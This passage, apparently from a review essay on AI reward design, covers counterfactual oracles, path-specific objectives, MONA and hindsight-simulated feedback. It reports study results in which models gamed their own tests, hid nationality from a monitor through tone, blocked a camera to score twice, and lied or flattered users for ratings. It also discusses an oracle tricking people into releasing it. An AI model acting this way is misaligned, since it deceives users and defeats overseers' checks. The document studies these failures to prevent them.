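The district then used the method as an audit. It retested more than a hundred classrooms under supervision, including some with suspicious answers and some with large gains that looked genuine. Scores fell sharply in the suspected classes but not in the others. The retest worked because teachers could not touch the answer sheets, but it could detect only falsified answers. A teacher who had spent the whole year on test questions and neglected everything else would have passed.

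### Forecasters with money at stake

Traders in a prediction market buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 and costs 5 cents, which implies a 5% chance. A trader who spends $500 on 10,000 contracts can expect to get the $500 back if the price is right. If the trader can raise the chance to 50%, the expected payout is $5,000. Influencing the event also raises a forecaster's expected score under the scoring rules, but only the trader can multiply the reward by buying more contracts, at least until the purchases push up the price.

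Prediction markets on what someone will say are especially easy to influence. In October 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out words that people had bet would be mentioned, including "blockchain" and "Web3". He told listeners that he had been following the market. This doesn't show that he profited, and his openness made it look more like a joke than a fraud. But he settled, in a few seconds, bets that other people had placed on what they expected to be an ordinary call.

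Traders who can't change an event may still be able to change its measurement. A market on a city's temperature pays according to a particular thermometer, and anyone who can reach it can easily warm it. An exchange can limit the incentive by capping stakes or by refusing questions whose outcome one person could determine. It could also rely on several instruments, much as a second test exposed the teachers in Chicago.

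### What carries over to AI

An assistant scored on the average outcome of the people it helps can raise its score by avoiding hard cases, as can a surgeon scored on the results of operations. It could do this without openly refusing anyone, by giving people with hard cases vague answers until they leave or by steering them towards a different request, as the booking model did when it talked users out of booking. If the developer discards unfinished conversations before computing the reward, the people who gave up are left out of the average, just as patients who never had surgery are left out of the surgeon's.

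Risk adjustment is likely to be harder for a chatbot than for a hospital. A user may mention in passing that they have no savings or have failed at something before, and a model could learn to act on such details even if the developer's adjustment ignores them. Risk aversion should matter less, since ordinary reinforcement learning maximises average reward and so gives the model no reason to avoid a case just because the result is uncertain.

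The restraints that work on people may not work on AI systems either. The Texas caseworkers came with their own idea of the job and kept it despite a bonus. Safety training can play a similar role in a language model, but Williams and colleagues found that training on users' approval can weaken its effect. A surgeon who wrongly refuses or mistreats a patient may also have to answer to colleagues or a court, whereas legal responsibility for an AI system falls on people and companies, who may not know what it has learned.

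A patient turned away by one surgeon can try another, who may have different habits, but a user discouraged by one copy of an AI model will probably get similar treatment from the next, and millions of people may consult copies of the same model. Developers can address this by removing the model's option to refuse, or by counting every person who asked for help, as Dranove and colleagues counted every heart-attack patient. They can also assign some users at random to a different assistant and measure the difference in outcomes, which hospitals can rarely do. Basing rewards on that difference would come close to rewarding the improvement itself, provided that the assistant could not influence how users reported their outcomes.

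## Rewards that ignore the AI's own influence

Rewarding an assistant for the difference it makes still rewards every way of making a difference, including steering. Designers can instead calculate the reward so that some of the AI's effects can't change it. Training a forecaster towards fixed points does this for its influence on the event. Zero-sum scoring does something similar for advisers, as does decoupled approval for agents that could tamper with their ratings. A more direct approach is to base the reward on a world that the AI's output did not affect, or on one in which a chosen part stayed as it would have been without that output.

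### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An oracle, in this literature, is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, deliberately assumed the worst about such a system. Their imagined oracle is vastly more intelligent than its users, and at least one answer would trick them into releasing it, which would earn it the highest possible reward. They designed the counterfactual oracle to be safe even then. It works in four steps:

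1. Somebody asks about a quantity that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit, and the oracle answers.
2. A random draw determines whether anyone will see the answer.
3. Usually people do see it, but the system first switches the oracle off with a reward of zero.
4. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone. It waits for the result, scores the answer with a proper scoring rule, and gives the oracle that score as its reward.

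In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is the result, S is the scoring rule, and I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 otherwise. The best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads o. Since an unread answer can't affect F, the assumption behind proper scoring rules holds again. An answer that tricked people into releasing the oracle would earn nothing, because people see only the answers that earn zero.

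Suppose Ana has a 40% chance of staying at the firm if she reads no forecast, and a chance of 0.3 + 0.5p if she reads the forecast p. An ordinary forecaster scored best here by announcing 100%. If the system hides one answer in a hundred, the counterfactual oracle's expected reward under the quadratic rule is

0.01 × [0.52 − 2(p − 0.4)²],

which is highest at 40%. Ana reads this forecast, and her chance of staying becomes 50%. The oracle had no reason to steer her, but it influenced her anyway, and its answer describes a world in which she never read it. She could try to correct the forecast to 50%. If believing 50% affects her as a forecast of 50% would, however, her chance becomes 55%, and further corrections lead towards the fixed point at 60%.

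Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the gap with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network learned only from forecasts that were kept hidden, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones.

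The experiment is a weak test of safety because the network could not gain by misleading anyone. An ordinary forecaster could also have reached zero error by forecasting the fixed point (10.5 for the same company). The result confirms that the oracle ignores its own influence, but it doesn't show that the design would restrain a system that could gain from lying.

Scoring only hidden answers also takes many live questions. A developer who hides one answer in a hundred would need about 512,000 questions to score 5,120 answers, the number Turtel and colleagues used. Hiding half would reduce this to 10,240, but nobody could use the hidden half. Asking several questions at once helps, because the developer can score all the answers hidden on one occasion.

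Past events are an easier source of answers that nobody could have acted on, but Hudson's warning about models trained only on past events applies. The counterfactual oracle must answer before the random draw, so it can't give honest answers only when they will be scored.

### What an unread forecast is good for

A counterfactual oracle is well suited to giving warnings. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. For example, a town needs to know how much damage a flood would do if nobody read the forecast. If the town reads the forecast and builds a barrier, the oracle's reward does not fall.

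The design is harder to use when an event happens only because somebody acts on the answer. A doctor might ask whether a new treatment will work, intending to use it only if the oracle predicts that it will. If the system hides the answer, nobody gives the treatment and there is no result to score. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require somebody to test the treatment whenever the answer is hidden. Random choice had a similar drawback for Ana, who sometimes had to take an option that no forecast favoured.

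Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects to asking an oracle what would happen if nobody read its answer. Anyone reading the answer knows that this premise is false, and if the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer describes a different situation from the one they are in. Heitzig would instead ask what will happen once people have read the answer. Because more than one prediction might stay accurate after being read (each is a "fixed point"), Heitzig would have the oracle report a set of probabilities so that it cannot choose among them.

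A reader may adopt any part of this set as their own forecast and act on it. The oracle must report the smallest set that matches the chances that could result. Heitzig proves that such a set always exists and that it is a single number if the answer has no influence. For yes/no questions, under a mild condition on how people react, a version restricted to intervals runs from the event's chance if nobody read the answer to the fixed point that repeated corrections would reach. For Ana, that interval would be 40% to 60%.

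The interval can leave out other fixed points. In Heitzig's example, a startup's chance of success has fixed points, or self-fulfilling values, at 10%, 80% and 90%. If the chance would be 30% without any forecast, corrections would bring the forecast down to 10%, and the oracle would report 10% to 30%, even though a forecast of 90% would also be self-fulfilling. A second version includes every fixed point, but here its interval would run from 10% to at least 90%, which is too wide to be much use to the founder. Both versions also need an estimate of how people would react to every report the oracle might make, but only the report it does make can be checked against events. Heitzig leaves this estimation as an open problem.

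### Oracles that affect one another

The counterfactual oracle's safety depends on what people do when they see no answer. Suppose that when the first oracle's answer is hidden, Ana asks a second oracle, which gives 40%. Her chance of staying is then 50% whenever the first oracle is scored, so its best answer is 50% instead of 40%. If each oracle serves as the other's backup, the best answer for each is 0.3 plus half the other's answer, and both end up at 60%. This is again a fixed point, and in other cases there could be several, as in the bank run.

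Copies of the same model could also bring back steering. An oracle that assumes its copy always gives the same answer would predict that if its hidden forecast is 100%, the published one is too. Ana would then have an 80% chance of staying, so a forecast of 100% would have the highest expected score, as it does for an ordinary forecaster. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid asking a second oracle the same question after hiding the first one's answer. A laboratory could enforce that rule on its staff, but a company could hardly stop its customers from asking another chatbot.

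The oracle must also gain nothing from making later questions easier. A published forecast earns zero, but it may persuade Ana to sign a lease, which makes next month's question about her easier to answer. If the system hides next month's forecast and training gives this month's forecast some credit for its score, the oracle again has an incentive to steer her. Each question must therefore be a separate episode, with no credit passing between them. Selection among learners can pass credit between episodes even when each learner's own training doesn't, as Krueger and colleagues' population-based experiments showed.

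Finally, the design does not protect against measurement tampering. The program that scores hidden answers still reads them, so an answer that exploited a fault in the program could raise the reward even if no person saw the answer.

### Answers too short to do harm

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a list of answers they consider safe. The list might contain only "yes" and "no", or the names of N companies. In the second case, the oracle could name the company whose shares it expects to do best over the next week and earn

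(N − r) / (N − 1),

where r is the company's actual rank. The best company earns 1 and the worst earns 0.

This limits what the oracle can do to its readers but doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the question is whether Ana will stay, and she reacts to "yes" as she would to a forecast of 100% and to "no" as she would to 0%. If she heard nothing, she would probably leave, so "no" would be the better prediction. But she leaves with probability 70% if the oracle says "no" and stays with probability 80% if it says "yes", so an oracle rewarded for being right will say "yes". Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions whose best answer is the same whether or not anyone hears it. They think the worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

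Combining short answers can also defeat the limit. If people trust any five-bit message, which allows 32 answers, they might ask two oracles for five bits each of a ten-bit message, which allows 1,024. The combined message could be harmful even if each half is harmless. The remedy is to check and reward the first half before asking for the second, which is possible only if the first half can be judged alone.

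The low-bandwidth oracle can handle some questions that the counterfactual oracle can't. To learn which research project to fund, a foundation could fund the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, then reward the oracle for how much better its choice turned out. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this judgement to be subjective. But if a person judges the projects, the oracle again has an incentive to control that person's opinion, and only the shortness of its answer limits its ability to do so.

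### Hiding the answer only in a model

Holtman's design hides answers only within the oracle's calculations, so people can read every answer. A machine learning system builds a model of the real world from past observations. The designer then specifies a "planning world", which is the same except that people always see a blank screen. The oracle works out which answer would best match later events in the planning world, and displays that answer in the real one. It therefore has no reason to choose an answer for its effects.

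It is hard for the system to learn what happens after a blank screen, because the real screen is never blank. Records of how people reacted to forecasts aren't enough. The system would estimate Ana's chance of staying at 30% if it treated a blank screen as a forecast of 0%, and at 55% if it treated it as a forecast of 50%. The true figure is 40%. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about this one as a blank screen would. Otherwise the system must sometimes actually hide its answer, which Holtman interprets as a form of exploration. The design is a mathematical specification, and Holtman reports no test of the oracle.

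*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a related approach for a system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Users could ask for the probability of an event assuming the system's output is deleted immediately. If that assumption contradicts the system's training data, any answer may look valid, so a second copy would assess whether revealing the first copy's answer could do harm.

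A later version of the proposal, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), would train the predictor on a fixed dataset, with no reward or selection that depends on the effects of its published answers. Even the choice among saved versions of the model could use only the fixed data. The predictor could still estimate the effects of publishing each possible answer, which answers Heitzig's objection about the wrong world. Separate software would decide what to publish, using rules that people wrote and could audit, so the choice would be made openly and not left to whatever the model had learned. For the bank with several fixed points, such a rule might favour the forecast with the lowest predicted harm.

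Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most

C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the probability would be at most one in 10,000. They argue that R is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards such coordination. These arguments are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure either quantity. The guarantee also excludes honest mistakes and misuse, and the step that turns ordinary text into suitable training data exists only as a list of requirements.

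### Leaving one kind of effect out of the reward

An assistant that acts for people can't be useful if its reward ignores all of its effects. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a reward that ignores only the effects that pass through "delicate" parts of the world. A part is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. Examples include a person's political beliefs and the program that computes an AI's reward.

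An ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximises the expected value of U(a, Z(a)), where U is the reward and Z(a) is the state of the delicate part after that action. A path-specific objective replaces this with

U(a, Z(ā)),

where Z(ā) is the state the delicate part would have been in after some default action ā. The agent gets credit for everything else that its action changes.

In Ana's case, the designers might treat what she expects from a job as delicate. Her rating after a year could then look like this:

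| Assistant's action | Rating Ana would give | Rating with her expectations held at the default |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Help her get shorter hours | 6 | 6 |
| Convince her that other jobs are worse | 8 | 5 |

An assistant rewarded with her actual rating would lower her expectations. An assistant rewarded under the path-specific objective would help her get shorter hours, although her final rating would be two points lower.

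Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a simple setting where an agent earns reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person blocks the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. The modified agent evaluates its options as if the person will stay there, so it takes the long route.

If the person has fallen in for some other reason, the modified agent takes the short route. It does the same after pushing the person in by accident, which sometimes happened when the researchers made 10% of its moves random. With those random moves, its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues consider this adaptability useful in many cases. But the objective gives the agent no reason to pull the person out, because it doesn't reward good effects on a delicate part of the world either.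 It would be a poor objective for Rosa's coach if the designers counted her craving for cigarettes as delicate, since reducing that craving is part of the coach's job.

### Influence without an incentive

An AI can still influence something it has no incentive to influence, so Farquhar and colleagues also need the delicate part to be stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political views may be fairly stable, since people already withstand pressure from many directions, but they acknowledge that stability is hard to prove.

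They tested a case without stability in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where seeing an article makes users like its topic more. They treated users' tastes as delicate, but not their loyalty, since a recommender may reasonably win loyalty by giving good service. The outer loop that selected among recommenders scored each one as if tastes had followed a default course. The researchers tried three defaults:

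- the tastes users had at the start
- the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations
- a simple rule in which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more popular with them at every step

All three slowed the change in tastes compared with ordinary selection, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended. But tastes still drifted, as they did somewhat even when a recommender chose articles at random. A recommender that predicts well repeatedly shows people the same topics, which strengthens their interest in those topics whether or not the recommender has an incentive to strengthen it.

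Accidental influence can also be systematically harmful. Suppose a reader clicks on 60% of the moderate articles they see and 65% of the extreme ones, which gradually radicalise them. A recommender rewarded only for clicks based on the reader's present tastes would still show the extreme articles. Farquhar and colleagues cite Armstrong and Gorman for the general point that an AI may systematically influence something correlated with its reward, even without an incentive to do so.

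### What the designer has to know

A path-specific objective requires a causal diagram that separates the delicate part of the world from the rest. The designer also has to observe the delicate part, which is difficult for beliefs, and make the ethical decision of what counts as delicate. Even then, the reward depends on a combination of events that never occurs. For example, nobody can show a reader a month of political articles and also observe what they would have clicked on if the articles hadn't affected their tastes. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments generally can't identify such effects beyond a single step. Designers can calculate the effects in a simulation, but for real people they need further assumptions.

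Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that remedies of this kind suit recommenders especially badly. Several proposed solutions to reward tampering assume that whatever the agent might tamper with doesn't affect the rest of what it observes. But a user's tastes affect every click, and the recommender learns what to show from clicks. Designers can't remove this link without preventing the system from learning, so tastes remain part of how the environment works.

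Kasirzadeh and Evans think one solution might carry over to recommenders. The designers would build a model of the user's tastes, freeze it, and reward the recommender for the engagement this model predicts instead of actual clicks. But someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting few political articles, because the frozen model would be out of date. Updating the model from clicks would solve this but also let the recommender's influence back into the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that designers need to distinguish natural changes in taste from induced ones, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

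Farquhar and colleagues' method offers a partial answer, because it can base each decision on the person's current tastes. The recommender would then follow a new interest in politics without being rewarded for creating it. However, it would also follow an interest it had created by accident. The method also needs a measurement of tastes, and Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that recommenders commonly have only records of behaviour.

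### Language models

No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained a language model with a counterfactual oracle's reward or a path-specific objective. The closest work uses similar tools for other purposes. *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025) prompts a language-model agent to draw a causal diagram of its task, consult it before acting and revise it along the way, but does not change the reward. *MONA* (2025) applies Everitt and colleagues' test for control incentives to a method that shortens the reward's horizon. Earlier, *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane and Ward, 2023) tried path-specific objectives against deception in two simple games.

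In a chatbot, a path-specific objective would leave little to reward, because almost everything a chatbot does for people works by changing their beliefs. If the assistant helps Ana get shorter hours by explaining how to negotiate, it does so by changing what she believes. If the designers treated all her beliefs as delicate, the assistant would lose credit for good advice as well as for manipulation. To treat only some of them as delicate, the designers would have to say which changes in belief are legitimate, and definitions of manipulation differ on that.

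The counterfactual oracle would be easier to try, at least for forecasting. Researchers could adapt the two-copy test for steering on live questions by showing people most of both copies' forecasts. They would score one copy on every forecast and the other only on a random sample that nobody saw. If only the first copy learned to steer, that would be direct evidence that hiding the scored forecasts keeps a language model from learning to steer.

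## Shorter and longer horizons for the reward

A reward given early can also leave out some of an AI's influence. Suppose Omar asks an online shop's assistant to recommend a dishwasher. The shop could reward the assistant based on a product expert's opinion of each message, Omar's rating when the chat ends, or his rating a year later. After a year Omar knows far more about the dishwasher, but the assistant has also had a year to influence him and the survey that collects his rating. Some researchers therefore want to shorten the reward's horizon, the time over which an action's effects count, while others want to lengthen it.

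### Crediting one step at a time

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step t to maximise the expected value of

r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …,

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. Myopic training keeps only r_t, which is the same as setting γ to 0. An action then earns nothing for making later rewards easier to get.

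For example, the assistant could open the chat by explaining the types of rack or by warning Omar that most dishwashers disappoint their owners. The expert would give the explanation 6 points and the warning 4. Omar's later rating would be 5 after the explanation and 9 after the warning, because the warning would lower his expectations. With γ at 1, the totals are 11 and 13, so ordinary training favours the warning. Myopic training counts only the expert's points, so it favours the explanation.

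If the only reward is Omar's later rating, however, myopic training gives the opening message no reward to learn from. In *MONA*, researchers at Google DeepMind fill this gap with the approval of an overseer, a person or system that judges each step. The overseer forecasts how much the step will help with the rest of the task, without seeing what it leads to. Training maximises

r_t + A_t,

where A_t is the approval, and still considers each step alone. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The careers adviser who graded Ana's assistant on the same afternoon was giving approval of this kind.

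An assistant trained this way can still carry out a long plan if the overseer approves of each step. It has an incentive to control the immediate result of its action and the overseer's approval, but not any later state or reward. The method therefore targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in an unwanted way that requires at least two coordinated steps.

### Three tasks with a trick in them

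*MONA* tests the method on three tasks. Ordinary and myopic training received the same rewards and differed only in whether a later reward counted towards an earlier step, so the comparison isolates the effect of that difference.

In the programming task, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a program. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. Gemini then wrote the program and earned a reward for passing its own tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then a program that passed them without solving the problem. Under MONA, its recorded reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

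In the loan task, Gemini rewrote an application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always indicated the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time.

Ordinary training taught the model to signal nationality covertly through the tone of its summary. It wrote favourably about the finances of a Welsh teacher, whose application was labelled for acceptance in the data, but stressed the thin margin between income and expenses when the same teacher was English. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers changed the nationality on otherwise identical applications, the ordinarily trained model's reward dropped sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

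The remaining task, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives figures for a version with a neural network:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the intended task |
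|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Heath took these figures from data the DeepMind researchers released, so the figures make the original result more precise but don't independently replicate it.

The researchers also tried a task with two bidders in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried this, sometimes signalling through the size of their bids, but went back to competing, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent. The researchers suspect a fault in the training set-up, but the result still shows that ordinary training doesn't always find a profitable trick.

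### What the overseer has to foresee

MONA earned less reward than ordinary training in these tasks, but most of the difference was reward that nobody wanted it to earn. In the loan task, it scored about as well as any model could without using nationality. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about the method's main drawback, the loss of good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise.

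*MONA* illustrates this drawback with a move by AlphaGo, a system that plays the board game Go. The move looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have disapproved, and Silver and Sutton warn about losing good actions in this way.

The loss needn't be total. The researchers prove that MONA does at least as well as a human expert if the approval for each possible step equals the future reward the expert could expect to earn after it. This is because MONA always picks the action that would leave the expert in the best position. It can therefore exceed human performance, but only if the overseer values each position correctly.

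In the loan task, the researchers tried to improve the approval by letting the overseer see some results. A frozen model read each summary and made the decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval. Discrimination returned even though the training was still myopic. The model in training learned to convey nationality through the sentiment of its summaries, and the frozen model's decisions reflected it.

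Asking a better forecaster can cause similar trouble. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without the overseer learning why. If the overseer waits to base its approval on the final result, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Developers therefore need an overseer who can foresee consequences well enough to teach useful behaviour without relying on outcomes. In Camera Dropbox, the DeepMind researchers added random errors to a perfect overseer's approval. The agent then needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors it still succeeded at some horizon without blocking the camera.

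Heath replaced the perfect overseer with two simple classifiers, one estimating the chance that the agent would do the intended task and the other the chance that it would cheat, and used the difference between the two estimates as the approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time and apparently failed in the rest. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The pilot therefore does not show whether such an overseer would remain safe once the agent became competent.

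### Deception in a single step

MONA doesn't discourage unwanted actions that earn immediate approval. In the programming task, the model could still pass its tests by writing a program that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. The shop's assistant could tell Omar that a machine has adjustable racks when it doesn't, and an expert who didn't check would approve. Flattery can also earn immediate approval. Developers can make each step small enough to judge, but that gets harder as systems become able to do more in one step.

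A step that earns approval on its merits might happen to set up a later trick. Selecting among trained models can also undo the effect of myopic training.

The DeepMind researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and recommended more monitoring instead. They also warned that ordinary training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it. The loan task shows that a model can learn to pass hidden information under a monitor, but it is weaker evidence that the monitor caused the hiding. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but it used tone instead. They suggest the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

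### Rating the advice after its consequences

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite concern, that people often rate advice too early. Omar's rating at the end of the chat depends partly on how he expects the dishwasher to turn out, and the assistant can influence that expectation. If it makes a false promise about the racks, he will be pleased when he gives his rating and won't discover the problem until the dishwasher arrives.

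Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, delays the rating without making anyone live through the consequences:

1. A real or simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy.
2. A language model simulates what happens next, such as the customer discovering whether the product has the required feature.
3. The customer, or another evaluator, sees this result and then gives the feedback that trains the assistant.

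Developers can keep the conversation out of the simulating model's prompt. The assistant's claims can then affect what the customer buys, but not what the simulation shows about the product. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant therefore has no incentive to distort the simulated outcome, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong.

They first tested this with simulated shoppers, who chose among three products whose features only the assistant could see. A shopper's utility was −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable purchase, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. After training on end-of-chat feedback, Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, earned an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the shoppers' average utility was −0.71. After training with hindsight, the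 rating was 0.41 and the utility was 0.18. Utility was still positive, at 0.12, when Llama-2-7B itself simulated the consequences.

In the human study, 200 people each tried to buy one product with the help of a Llama-3-8B model trained in one of these two ways. They asked about features and prices, received answers the model had written in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

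| Result | Trained on end-of-chat feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome were almost identical, so a company relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant. This is good evidence that real people can fail to notice false advice when they rate it, and that training on better-informed feedback reduces the harm.

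It is much weaker evidence about long-term satisfaction. The purchases were imaginary, and the "hindsight" came within a session that usually took about five minutes. Participants learned only whether the product had the feature they wanted. An expert with the product's specifications could have caught the same false claims before the purchase. So the benefit came from giving the rater a missing fact, which doesn't always require a longer wait.

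The method also failed in a case much like Omar's. A simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two machines had them, one for $950 and one for $770. The hindsight-trained assistant said only the $950 machine had them. The customer bought it, and checking its racks would have revealed nothing wrong. The purchase still scored 0.81 on the researchers' own measure. Liang and colleagues attribute the failure to showing customers the result of their own choice but not the alternatives. They also trained a model with full information about every option, but real customers rarely get that.

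### Aiming at well-being

Anderson and colleagues would extend the horizon to weeks or longer for conversations about relationships, habits and hard decisions. They ask companies to train and evaluate at least one mode for long-term well-being and make it widely available as an option. They would keep ordinary assistants, whose users can often judge at once whether a program runs or a summary is accurate.

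Their main example is someone who keeps asking whether a romantic interest really likes them. Each reply that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable and comforting. Over several weeks, such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, but a rater judging one reply at a time would not penalise them.

The proposal requires developers to decide what to measure, when and for whom. The reward might depend on regret, clarity or progress towards a goal. A person's answer may depend on when they are surveyed, and if the assistant has changed that person's preferences, developers must decide whose judgement counts. Anderson and colleagues also want constraints on harm to other people, since advice that satisfies one partner in a quarrel may hurt the other. Users would choose whether the assistant should carry out requests, think a problem through with them or challenge them.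 The assistant would have to explain its disagreements, and users could overrule it.

They suggest several training signals, at different costs:

- The cheapest scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone see another person's perspective. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict better outcomes.
- A more expensive option trains a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its opening part, and uses the predictions to reward individual replies.
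- The most expensive compares whole conversations by their later results, such as which of them people regretted less.

Late results are hard to learn from because so much else affects them. Suppose satisfaction ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points and better advice raises the average by 0.1. A developer would need about 800 ratings of each version before the expected difference was as large as its standard error. If flattery raised the average by a full point, eight ratings of each would be enough. Even with a long horizon, training will therefore tend to find whatever has the largest effect on the eventual rating, whether or not that is honest help.

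Predicting results early makes learning faster but doesn't change what the training rewards. If people who lower their standards later report less regret, an accurate prediction model will give high scores to replies that lead people to lower their standards. Anderson and colleagues recognise that such predictions help only with assigning credit, and that developers must still specify the right objective. They want explicit limits on manipulation and unjustified agreement, which would help if developers could detect both reliably.

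To address objections about privacy and paternalism, they would make follow-ups voluntary, collect as little data as possible, and let users leave the mode at any time. They concede that defaults and labels can still steer people's choices. Voluntary follow-ups also leave room for hard-case avoidance, since an assistant could discourage dissatisfied users from answering. The proposal argues for measuring late outcomes but includes no experiment to show that training on them would improve anyone's life.

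### Omar's dishwasher under each reward

The choice of horizon determines which failures the shop can detect and which ones it rewards:

| What the assistant might do | Expert approves each message | Omar rates the chat at once | Omar rates it after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie about the racks | The expert can check the specification | Omar doesn't know yet | Omar has found out |
| Keep quiet about a cheaper machine | The expert can check the range | Omar doesn't know | Omar may never know |
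| Recommend a machine that breaks after ten months | The expert must foresee it | Omar doesn't know yet | Omar has found out |
| Lower Omar's standards over several months | Later effects earn no credit | There is too little time | A higher rating earns more reward |
| Alter the survey or its timing | The survey doesn't affect the reward | This can raise the reward | This can raise the reward, with more time to do it |
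| Give good advice that seems odd | It earns little if the expert disapproves | It earns little if Omar dislikes it | It earns more if it works |

The expert's column assumes that the expert knows the products and sees through misleading explanations.

*MONA* argues that for future systems with superhuman abilities, judging actions in advance and dealing with single-step deception by other means will be safer than relying on hindsight. That seems right for an assistant that can write to Omar for a year, change his order or edit the shop's records. The argument is less convincing for an assistant that answers a few questions and then has no further contact with him, because its most likely failure is a false claim, which a later rating would expose.

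Simulated hindsight falls between the two. If the simulation leaves out the delivery and the survey, the assistant can't tamper with them, much as a counterfactual oracle can't gain by influencing readers when nobody reads its answer. But the simulated customer has still read the assistant's messages, so the assistant can raise the rating by using them to lower the customer's standards. A simulated year also leaves out any breakdowns that the simulating model doesn't predict.

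The shop could train the assistant on the expert's approval and use ratings from a year later only to check the results. Anderson and colleagues also suggest using follow-ups for evaluation before training on them. The expert would want to learn from those ratings too, but if the expert learned from them which messages make customers report satisfaction, the approval would again depend on outcomes that the assistant can influence. Repair records from people who never used the assistant would be safer, because they show which machines last but not which messages raise ratings.
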